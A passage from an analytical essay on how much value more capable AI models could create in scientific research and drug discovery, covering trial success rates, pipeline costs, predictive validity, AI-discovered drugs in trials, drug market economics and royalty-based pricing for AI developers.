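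The advantage disappears as more AI workers move into research. If AI could do both kinds of work equally well and the percentages held at any scale, output would be highest with between a sixth and a third of all work going to research. That is several times the present share, but most work would still be outside research, as Erdil and Barnett claim.

They also doubt that AI will master research before other jobs. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do needed abstract reasoning alone. Just one of the five most important tasks did. The others involved handling samples, using equipment or directing a long study. They argue that an AI system able to do all of this could already do most other jobs too. The survey of scientists fits their view of laboratory work, since the bottleneck is moving towards experiments.

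*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI research in particular may be automated early because its researchers earn high salaries, few regulations apply to it, and AI companies understand it better than they understand nursing. It also argues that exceptional ability matters more in research than in most jobs. A scientist can succeed with one excellent idea among many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable in every operation. A model that is occasionally brilliant and often wrong could therefore be useful in research first, provided somebody can afford to test its suggestions.

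One commenter on that post objected that a cure for cancer would be worth far more than its effect on the economy. This is a fair criticism of any comparison based on productivity, which mostly leaves out longer and healthier lives. The same commenter thought Erdil and Barnett paid too little attention to people and AI working together. AI can change how fast a field moves without doing a scientist's whole job, as it has in mathematics.

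They also pointed out that automating parts of research, including programming, had not yet led to an explosion of progress. This was reasonable in 2025, when coding agents were much weaker, but the argument has held up less well. By METR's estimate for Anthropic, AI capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did then, although that is evidence about AI research and not about chemistry.

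In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two authors accepted that AI will eventually match or surpass people at practically everything. But he did not see why that would make research the main source of value, because the same AI could do all the other work too.

On revenue, the evidence so far favours Erdil and Barnett. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and customer support is growing fastest. But their argument is about the total value of AI, and the value of making a model more capable could be distributed quite differently. A standard model can already answer many support questions, so a better one adds little there. On scientific research tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of the best open-weight model then available. Research could therefore account for a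 modest share of AI's total value but a much larger share of the value added by the next improvement. How much larger depends on how many ordinary jobs also need a better model, and there still seem to be plenty, such as long projects and physical work.

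## Drug discovery: which steps more intelligence speeds up

Developing a medicine takes reasoning and years of experiments on animals and people. AI can already do a good deal of the reasoning, but most drug candidates still fail when tested in patients. A more capable model could help by finishing the early work sooner, or by picking candidates that are more likely to work. These two improvements would have quite different effects on how many new medicines reach patients.

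### From a target to an approved drug

A project begins with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists design a molecule that acts on the target, then make and test variants until one looks strong and safe enough to be a drug. Researchers then test it in animals, mainly for toxic effects. Trials in people follow in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes them. In Phase I, researchers look for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. In Phase II, they look for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. In Phase III, they compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then asks the FDA to approve the drug.

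Historically, about 52% of drugs have passed Phase I, 29% of those have passed Phase II, and 58% of those have passed Phase III. The FDA has approved about 91% of the drugs that got that far. The chance that a drug entering trials wins approval is therefore

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.08

or 8%. The rates may since have worsened. A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026) cites figures from the data company Citeline of 47%, 28% and 55% for the three phases and 6.7% overall.

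The table shows how many attempts each approved drug requires. Costs per attempt vary widely between diseases, so the figures given are round numbers for illustration. The success rates before Phase I are also round, illustrative numbers. The times include the gaps between trials.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success | Attempts per approved drug | Cost per attempt | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
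| Designing a molecule | 3 | 50% | 38 | $10 million | $377 million |
| Animal tests | 1 | 67% | 19 | $5 million | $94 million |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 52% | 12.6 | $15 million | $188 million |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 29% | 6.5 | $40 million | $261 million |
| Phase III | 3 | 58% | 1.9 | $150 million | $284 million |
| Filing and review | 1 | 91% | 1.1 | $40 million | $44 million |
| Total | 12 | – | – | – | $1.25 billion |

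The table has no row for choosing a target because this step has no typical time or cost. Companies often rely on decades of published academic research that they didn't pay for.

Published estimates of the total are higher. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives up to $2.6 billion and up to 15 years. The consultancy Deloitte puts the average at $2.67 billion for the 20 largest drugmakers (Kulkarni, 2026, *Quantifying the ROI*). Many such estimates include the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up. A study cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* found that the three phases of cancer drug trials take 10.8 years on average and cost $671 million, including failures and the cost of capital.

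### What AI does at each step

Better reasoning could help most in choosing a drug's target. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* explains that most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks, but the locks are the wrong ones. AI can search genetic and patient data for better targets. The Swiss drugmaker Novartis says AI helped it find five targets for kidney disease, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026).

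So far, however, companies have used AI more to design molecules than to find targets. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) examined projects at small drug companies and found that the largest group used AI to design molecules, typically for known targets. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programs against each of the world's eight most popular targets, and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

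AI has made designing molecules much faster. Novo Nordisk told reporters that it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight, which cuts the total from 64 weeks to about 12. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that AI companies reach a candidate ready for animal tests in 13 to 18 months, instead of the three to four years that traditional methods take. The newest AI models produce working antibody designs 16–20% of the time, a hundredfold improvement. Drugmakers also use AI to predict safety problems, so they can drop some dangerous molecules before paying for animal tests.

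AI has done less for trials. The French drugmaker Sanofi says an AI analysis saved it at least a year on an asthma drug by letting it skip a study to choose the dose. More often, AI helps with paperwork, such as writing trial documents and regulatory filings. Bijan Salehizadeh, a health investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fears that AI will keep helping only with paperwork and not with the expensive part, signing up hospitals and patients at hundreds of sites.

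Roland's industry-wide figures partly support that fear. The average time from first trial to approval rose in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade. Recruitment took longer, and the gaps between trials grew.

### Faster design or better choices

Suppose AI made designing a molecule instantaneous and free. The approval rate would stay at 8%, because the same share of drugs would fail in people. Now suppose that AI instead chose targets and molecules well enough to raise success in Phase II from 29% to 45%. The approval rate becomes

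0.52 × 0.45 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.12

or 12%. The next table compares both changes, using the costs and times above, and adds a reform that halves the time and cost of trials.

| Change | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Cost per approved drug | Years for a successful drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | $1.25 billion | 12 |
| Free, instantaneous design | 8 | $0.87 billion | 9 |
| Phase II success of 45% | 12 | $0.92 billion | 12 |
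| Trials at half the time and cost | 8 | $0.88 billion | 8.5 |
| All three | 12 | $0.39 billion | 5.5 |

Making design free would save slightly more money than making better choices. A company pays for 38 design projects per approved drug, so the savings add up. Real savings would be smaller, because the company would still have to pay for making the molecules and testing them in a laboratory.

Better choices produce more medicines from the same trials. Suppose companies start trials of 100 drugs every year and win eight approvals. Instantaneous design would bring each approval forward by three years, so patients would get about 24 drugs early, but companies would still win eight approvals a year. Raising Phase II success to 45% would instead add more than four approvals every year, and after five or six years those extra approvals would outnumber the 24 drugs that arrived early.

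If companies spent all their savings on more projects, free design would give them 43% more drugs, and better choices would give them 36% more. But free design would require 43% more trials in every phase, while better choices would require 36% more Phase III trials and fewer Phase I and Phase II trials than today. So which improvement is worth more depends a lot on whether money or trial capacity is scarcer.

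Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, told the Financial Times that within a decade AI could cut average drug development time from 12 years to eight. He also hopes the approval rate will rise from 8% to 12%. That would be an excellent result by industry standards, though 88% of drugs would still fail.

### Why a better test beats more molecules

Enormous gains in the speed of drug research didn't make drugs cheaper to develop. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster from the 1970s on. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. People call this trend Eroom's law, a name that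 spells "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law of ever-cheaper computing.

Scannell and Bosley's explanation concerns the tests researchers use to choose among molecules, such as experiments on cells or mice. They measure a test's predictive validity by the correlation between its scores and how well the molecules would do in people. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks drugs perfectly, and 0 means it is useless.

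A simplified version of their model shows why this correlation matters so much. Suppose both the test scores and the true quality of the molecules follow a bell curve, and a company screens N molecules and picks the one with the highest score. On average, its true quality is

quality = ρ · z(N)

where ρ is the correlation and z(N) is the average top score among N molecules. Both z(N) and quality are in standard deviations above the average molecule. The top score rises very slowly as N grows, from 3.9 for 10,000 molecules to 4.9 for a million.

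| Molecules screened | Quality with ρ = 0.4 | With ρ = 0.5 | With ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the chosen molecule about as much as screening 100 times as many molecules. Scannell and Bosley's full model, which measures how often a chosen drug succeeds, gives a similar result when good drugs are rare. Raising the correlation by 0.1 often helps more than screening 10 times as many molecules, and can help more than screening 100 times as many. Many researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice.

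Running more tests doesn't easily make up for using poor ones. In an example where one candidate in ten is good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good one for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 require screening 70 candidates to find a good one, and still lead to more wrong choices. A second test can make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first one's errors.

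Scannell and Bosley suspect that when a test predicts human response well, companies soon find good drugs, and research moves on to diseases with worse tests. This is a plausible explanation of Eroom's law, but they did not directly measure the decline in how well tests predict, and companies rarely know how closely their test results correlate with human response.

The value of a more capable AI model therefore depends on how a company uses it. If the model proposes more molecules for the same tests, the company moves down the table and gains little. If it predicts human response better than cells and mice do, the company moves to the right. A model that learns only to reproduce the results of a mouse test will probably share the test's faults.

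Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, says researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The data on human cells are also messy, and the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe doubts that anyone knows how to clean them up. Still, Levitt would not be surprised if AI could predict Phase III trial results within five years.

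### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The most widely cited evidence is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 drugs and vaccines from companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports from that analysis that 21 of 24 drugs (about 87%) succeeded in Phase I and four of ten succeeded in Phase II.

The Phase I result is too good to be luck if the usual rate is 52%, but chance could easily explain the Phase II result. If the true Phase II success rate were 29%, at least four drugs in ten would succeed about a third of the time. The 95% interval for the true Phase II rate is 12% to 74%.

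*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase I mainly tests the molecule's properties, such as how safe it is and how long it stays in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* points out that many AI companies chose familiar targets, where safety problems are less likely, which may also have helped their drugs in Phase I. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" for drugs that involved very different amounts of AI, and that many of the results come from the companies themselves.

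Roland's more careful comparison covers only projects whose use of AI the researchers could verify. At small companies, 75% of AI projects succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other projects. Phase II success was about the same for both groups. This is encouraging, because if AI merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. With 75% success in Phase I and historical rates afterwards, 11.5% of drugs would win approval, nearly as many as with a Phase II rate of 45%. But Roland's sample is small too, and success rates for the whole industry haven't changed.

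In 2026, PYMNTS reported a more optimistic figure, that 45% of drugs from AI companies advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, but warned that the clinical data are limited. The 45% may be an update of an earlier figure from the research firm PitchBook. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives PitchBook's rates as 40% and 29%, and notes that AI companies had completed just 10 trials. One more success would raise the rate from 40% (four out of 10) to 45% (five out of 11). It would take about 70 completed Phase II trials to distinguish a true rate of 45% from one of 29% with reasonable confidence.

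Those trials will take years. In March 2026, researchers counted 129 AI drug candidates in human trials, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were in early phases. Some well-known candidates have already failed, including a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Because most drug candidates fail anyway, individual failures are weak evidence about whether AI improves drug discovery.

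Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, acknowledges that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate than others, and says too few have completed late-stage development. Ren has a commercial interest in saying otherwise, so this is probably a fair summary of the evidence. Primack and Rychlewski report that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

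### The two drugs to watch

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its tracker on November 18, 2026. Two drugs in late development will provide the best evidence yet, though on different questions.

Rentosertib, from Insilico, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says that AI both chose its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Rentosertib therefore tests whether AI can find new drug targets as well as design new molecules.

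In an early Phase II trial, 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. The result is promising, but each dose group was very small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

The Phase III trial began in September 2026. In it, 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites will receive rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry, so the trial will take about three years, although each patient takes part for only one. Most of the other two years is probably recruitment. Filling the trial by October 2028 means recruiting about 13 patients a month, or about one every four months at each site. AI that matches patients to trials could shorten recruitment considerably.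 But even if recruitment were instant, doctors would still need a year to see whether the patients' lungs got worse.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, is much closer to reaching patients. Takeda says the FDA has accepted it for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. In two Phase III trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. In a separate trial, it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for a rival pill, Sotyktu.

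People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered. BioSpace called it AI-designed in the headline *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Nimbus Therapeutics, which found the drug, combined physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound from 2020. The software came from Schrödinger, whose chief executive says people didn't hear about this work because the company wasn't calling it AI.

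The label matters less than the fact that researchers already knew the target. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, that will be good evidence that computation can design a better compound for a known target. It will provide little evidence about whether AI can find new targets, and none about the frontier models of 2026, which didn't exist when Nimbus found the compound.

### Are trials the bottleneck?

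Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about clinical trial policy, argues that AI companies exaggerate what intelligence can do for medicine. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), Teslo says that trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug, and that spending billions to speed up the work before trials won't fix this. Trials also produce the human data that better AI models would need, so slow trials hold back AI as well.

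Teslo gives several examples of good science held back by cost. Doctors saved an American infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone, but high manufacturing costs, due partly to regulation, make it hard to do the same for other children. The company Adaptimmune brought two important therapies for rare cancers to market but still struggled to survive because of how much they had cost to develop.

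Teslo uses China as an example of what quicker trials can do. Its biotech companies now account for more than half of large Western drugmakers' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. ChinaTalk's *Clinical Trial Abundance, Made in China* explains that doctors at major Chinese hospitals can start trials of cell and gene therapies with approval from local committees, without waiting for a national regulator. This suggests that quicker trials helped, but China also trained many more scientists over that decade, so trial rules can't explain all of its rise.

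Eroom's law, another of Teslo's examples, fits the argument less well. It shows that better laboratory tools alone don't produce more drugs. But if Scannell and Bosley are right, the main problem was that researchers chose the wrong drugs to test, which better predictions could fix. Teslo also notes that the decline has eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has improved predictions.

Patel made a similar point in his February interview with Amodei, saying that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei agreed and said trials would become much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

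Patel's point is stronger for money than for time. In the illustrative pipeline, companies spend $734 million on trials for each approved drug, but only $205 million on the drug that succeeds. The other 72% goes to drugs that fail. A perfect predictor of which drugs will succeed could therefore remove most of the cost of trials without any change in regulation. But the successful drug would still spend seven years in trials unless the trials themselves became shorter.

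Better drugs would also make some trials smaller. To detect an average benefit of d standard deviations, a trial with the usual standards of evidence needs roughly

patients per group = 16 / d²

A two-group trial needs about 356 patients for a drug with a benefit of 0.3 and about 89 for one with a benefit of 0.6, so doubling the benefit cuts the number needed by three quarters. This supports Amodei's suggestion that regulators could relax some requirements when drugs work unmistakably well. He said the present system developed around drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects.

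Safety testing limits how small and short trials can be. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, however effective the drug is. Finding a side effect that takes five years to appear means following patients for five years. Regulators could approve a drug sooner and keep monitoring patients afterwards, but they would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, and a smarter model couldn't eliminate it.

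Amodei and Teslo disagree less than their reputations suggest. Amodei told Patel he worries that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval process can handle them, and he wants to reform that process. They differ mainly on how much better AI will get at choosing drugs before that reform happens. The trial results so far support Teslo's view, since they show no convincing improvement in Phase II. But the drugs in those trials came from older AI, and a drug that a 2026 frontier model helped to choose would probably not finish Phase II until around 2030.

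## What a new medicine earns and what it is worth

Drug companies base what they pay for a better AI model on what the resulting medicines will earn, which is usually a small fraction of what those medicines are worth to patients. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, expects the world medicine market to grow by 5–8% a year to about $2.6 trillion in 2030, which implies spending of $1.8–2.0 trillion in 2025. Drugmakers spend roughly $300 billion a year on research. One of the best-selling drugs, Merck's cancer treatment Keytruda, brought in $29.5 billion in 2024, less than 2% of the world total.

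If AI developers collected a 5% royalty on every medicine sold worldwide, old or new, they would share about $100 billion a year. Anthropic alone would need about $180 billion a year to cover its compute commitments. Drugs could become a large business for AI developers, but drug royalties couldn't cover the whole AI industry's costs unless the world spent far more on medicine.

### What limits a drug's sales

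A cure can use up its own market. In 2013 the American company Gilead launched Sovaldi, a cure for hepatitis C, at $84,000 a course. Gilead's hepatitis C sales reached $19.1 billion in 2015, then fell to $3.7 billion by 2018, even though the drugs worked as well as ever. Rival cures had arrived, insurers had used the competition to win large discounts, and cured patients didn't need a second course.

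Competing drugs limit the price of a new medicine even when they are worse. In 2009, a new gout drug called Uloric cost at least $4.50 a day, while the most common older treatment cost 10 to 50 cents. Many European health systems let a company price the first drug of its kind fairly freely, but tie the prices of later drugs of that kind to the first one's price.

Patents last 20 years, but trials use up much of that time. In the illustrative pipeline from the previous section, a company that patents a molecule before animal tests has about 11 years of protected sales left after approval. Each year that AI saves in trials adds a year of protected sales, but time saved before the patent application adds none. Pharmacy Times' *Oncology, Immunology Projected to Lead Global Spending From 2024 to 2028* reports a forecast that drugs losing protection would cost their makers $192 billion of sales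 in ten leading markets. Spending on cholesterol drugs fell for a decade after the leading products lost protection, according to the IQVIA Institute's *The Global Use of Medicines 2025* (2025).

What payers are willing to spend ultimately limits what a new medicine can earn. England's health service, for example, normally pays no more than about £35,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Even a drug that is good value can be unaffordable if every patient is treated at once. A $50,000 cure for ten million people would cost $500 billion, about a quarter of what the world spends on medicines in a year.

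### Companies develop more drugs for bigger markets

The effect of market size on drug development is hard to measure because a good drug creates its own market. The economists Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by using the ageing of America's baby boomers. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, held those patterns fixed, and calculated how changes in population and income alone would have changed each market over 30 years. When a potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%, and the number with new active ingredients rose by 4–6%.

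This response looks so large because a 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales. Measured against actual sales, the elasticity is about 1 to 1.5, so a market with twice the sales gets at least twice as many new drugs.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. They studied sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, and used data on population, deaths from each type of disease and national income to isolate changes in demand. They estimated an elasticity of 0.23, which implies that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to produce one more new drug.

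| Size of market compared with another | New drugs if the elasticity is 1 | New drugs if it is 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10% as many | 59% as many |
| Half | 50% | 85% |
| Double | 200% | 117% |
| Ten times | 1,000% | 170% |

The lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. It covers sales outside the United States, and most earlier studies that Dubois and colleagues review also found elasticities below 1, often around 0.5.

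They offer a simple model of why the response is weak. Patients differ in which drug suits them, and companies keep entering the market until the last one only just breaks even. Then

number of drugs = √(m · t / 2K)

where m is potential demand, t is how much patients mind taking a drug that suits them less well, and K is the cost of developing a drug. Four times the demand brings only twice as many drugs, because additional rivals push prices down. To explain an elasticity below 1 relative to actual sales, the cost K must also rise as the market grows, perhaps because companies have already found the easiest drugs.

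The formula also implies that if AI halves the cost of developing a drug, the number of drugs rises by 41%. But when every company just breaks even, the industry's revenue equals the number of drugs times the development cost K, so it falls by 29%. Patients get more drugs at lower prices, while drugmakers have less revenue to pay AI developers.

### Rare diseases and antibiotics

A drugmaker can make up for a rare disease's small number of patients only by charging a very high price. If a drug must earn $2.5 billion over ten years, it needs $250 a year from each of a million patients, or $500,000 a year from each of 500. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 made smaller markets more attractive with tax credits and seven years of protection from competitors. Acemoglu and Linn cite research finding that deaths among people with rare diseases then fell relative to other deaths.

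AI that made development much cheaper could therefore do the most good where markets are small. If development cost a tenth as much, the price of a drug for 500 patients would fall to $50,000 per patient per year, which many insurers already pay for other drugs. A cheaper drug for a million patients would also help, but companies would probably have developed it even at the old cost.

Antibiotics have the opposite problem, since many people need them but a valuable new one may hardly sell. Doctors keep it in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and patients take it for days rather than years. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt in 2019. A smarter model might find better antibiotics, but it wouldn't fix the low sales. Britain now pays some makers a fixed yearly fee regardless of how much of the drug the health service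 uses.

Basic science seems to follow the market less than drug companies do. When the American government began subsidising prescription drugs for older people through Medicare Part D in 2006, companies ran more early trials for the conditions that benefited most. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found no effect on biomedical research in the following decade. Academics with good AI models could therefore make progress on neglected diseases, although somebody would still have to pay for the trials.

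### What people would pay for a longer life

Economists estimate the value of better health from what people will give up for slightly lower risks, such as the extra pay workers require to do dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. If the person saved would live another 40 years, that is $250,000 per year of life.

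Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used this approach in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006). They estimated that permanently cutting American cancer deaths by 1% would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and that a cure would be worth about $50 trillion. At an interest rate of 4%, $50 trillion is equivalent to $2 trillion a year forever, about what the world now spends on medicines.

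The returns to medical progress hardly diminish. Preventing the last 1% of cancer deaths is worth about as much as preventing the first 1%, and progress against one disease makes progress against others more valuable. Someone who survives cancer at 60, for example, has more reason to care about a dementia drug.

Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair took this further in *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021). Curing one disease leaves an old person at risk from all the others, while slower ageing would delay most of them and keep people healthier in the extra years. They estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion, so the average value of an added year falls by only about 3%. These estimates are some of the best support for the view that the value of solving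 hard problems keeps rising, although they don't cover how much harder the tenth year would be to achieve than the first.

Nobody could pay these sums. The $367 trillion is more than ten times America's yearly output, and a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a tiny risk may not have $10 million to avoid certain death. The estimates also depend on income, so the same method gives a lower value for a malaria cure for poor families than for a heart drug for rich ones. They usually leave out the grief a death causes other people and the cost of finding the treatment. Longer lives also bring higher medical bills. Murphy and Topel calculated that growth in medical spending offset 36% of the value of the longer lives Americans gained between 1970 and 2000.

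### A cure worth far more than its sales

Suppose a company develops a cure for a disease that 100,000 people get each year, and the cure gives each of them four more healthy years. If a healthy year is worth $250,000, the cure is worth $1 million to each patient. The company collects $50,000 per patient after discounts, roughly what Gilead got for a course of its hepatitis C cures. The company's patent protects sales for 12 years, and then generic versions cost $1,000.

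| | Per patient | Per year | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to patients | $1 million | $100 billion | $4 trillion |
| Company's sales, years 1–12 | $50,000 | $5 billion | $60 billion |
| Generic sales, years 13–40 | $1,000 | $0.1 billion | $2.8 billion |

While the patent lasts, the cure is worth 20 times its sales. Over 40 years, the company's sales come to 1.5% of the cure's value, or 2.6% if we discount future years at 5%. Its profit is smaller, because it must cover its costs, including those of projects that failed. The gap between the cure's value and the company's earnings helps to explain why the social return to research is so much higher than the private one.

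An AI developer with a 2% royalty would collect $1.2 billion of the $4 trillion. That would be a good return on the tokens used on one project, but it is three cents for every $100 of benefit to patients.

### Paying for results

Amodei's example of a molecular change worth tens of millions of dollars is an argument for charging by results rather than by the token. Under results-based pricing, the customer pays less or nothing to use the model, and pays more if the work succeeds.

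In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief wrote that licensing, intellectual property agreements and results-based pricing would "share in the value created" as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery (Friar, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, 2026). Some users took this as a claim on their own discoveries. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the idea concerned partnerships with large organisations, not individual users (The Decoder, *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). In February, Altman suggested that OpenAI could cover a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty, but said it had no such partnerships yet (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). The next day Albergotti predicted that the plan would fail (*Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, 2026).

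The arithmetic gives some reason for doubt. Suppose a developer provides its model in return for a 2% royalty, and an approved drug earns $1 billion a year for ten years. The royalties total $200 million. But in the illustrative pipeline, only one design project in 38 leads to an approved drug, and sales begin 12 years after the project starts. If the developer wants a 10% yearly return, the royalty is worth only about $1 million per project when the project starts. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, that would buy 25 billion tokens, and a large project could use more.

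The royalty does reward a better model, since raising the chance of approval by half would make the royalty worth about $1.5 million. But a drugmaker would agree to a royalty only if competing models couldn't deliver the same improvement for an ordinary fee. The two sides would also have to agree on how much of a drug's success was due to the AI, after a decade of work by hundreds of people.

OpenAI and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk announced a partnership in April. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI would receive a share of drug sales, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. OpenAI has reportedly let some large customers pay only when its AI succeeds, but the example in Subscription Insider's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Works, Report Says* is customer support, where both sides soon know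 whether a problem is solved. Ilancheran (2026) reviewed 50 AI deals in *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map* and judged that results-based pricing suits clearly defined processes but is much harder to apply to drug discovery.

### What AI drug deals pay

Specialist AI drug companies already have a form of results-based contract, in which a drugmaker pays some money upfront and promises more if a drug reaches certain milestones, such as starting a trial or winning approval. Press releases usually quote the total of both, which the AI company collects only if nearly everything goes right.

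PYMNTS puts AI drug discovery investment and licensing deals at $46 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $43 billion in all of 2025. Singh's figure for AI partnerships announced in 2025 is lower, at just over $15 billion, probably in part because it leaves out investment in AI companies. Several of the largest deals paid 2% upfront, so an announced value of $5 billion meant $100 million in upfront cash.

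Small upfront payments are normal for early-stage drugs. Across all drug licensing, companies paid 6% upfront in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026). The next table shows the report's median figures for cancer drugs that large drugmakers licensed between 2024 and mid-2026. The last column divides one median by the other. Most stages had only a handful of deals.

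| Stage when the companies signed | Upfront payment | Announced total | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $51 million | $1.0 billion | 5% |
| Animal tests | $45 million | $540 million | 8% |
| Phase I | $80 million | $1.3 billion | 6% |
| Phase II | $100 million | $1.2 billion | 8% |
| Phase III | $700 million | $1.9 billion | 37% |

Drugmakers pay for evidence from patients, and most AI projects don't have it yet. Even so, 2% is low for discovery work, which suggests buyers placed little value on AI companies' promises.

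Insilico's revenue is small compared with the headline value of its deals. By September, the company's 2026 deals had a potential value of $7.3 billion. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $106.3 million, mostly from licensing and milestone payments. That was nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and the company made a profit of $35.5 million.

Insilico's Ren Feng told City News Service that buyers of a finished drug candidate look at how well it works, how safe it is and how it differs from rivals: "They don't care whether it was made using AI or by people." Buyers do judge the AI, along with the scientists using it, when they hire a company before a project begins. So an AI company can charge a high price for a good molecule, but not extra because AI designed it.

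### Owning the drug

An AI developer that wants more than a fee can develop drugs itself. Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio in April 2026, reportedly for $400 million in stock (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*). In July it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, and in October it announced drug programmes of its own. OpenAI stayed closer to selling tools when it bought Orchestra Bio that month, since Orchestra makes software for managing other companies' drug projects. Ellis-Taitt quotes one investor who expects a leading AI developer to buy a whole drug company in 2027.

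An AI developer that owns its drugs keeps all of their profit and avoids arguments over how much credit the AI deserves. It also pays for the failures, which account for most of the cost of drug development. Owning drugs benefits the developer only if its model chooses them better than other companies can, and trials have yet to show that any AI does.

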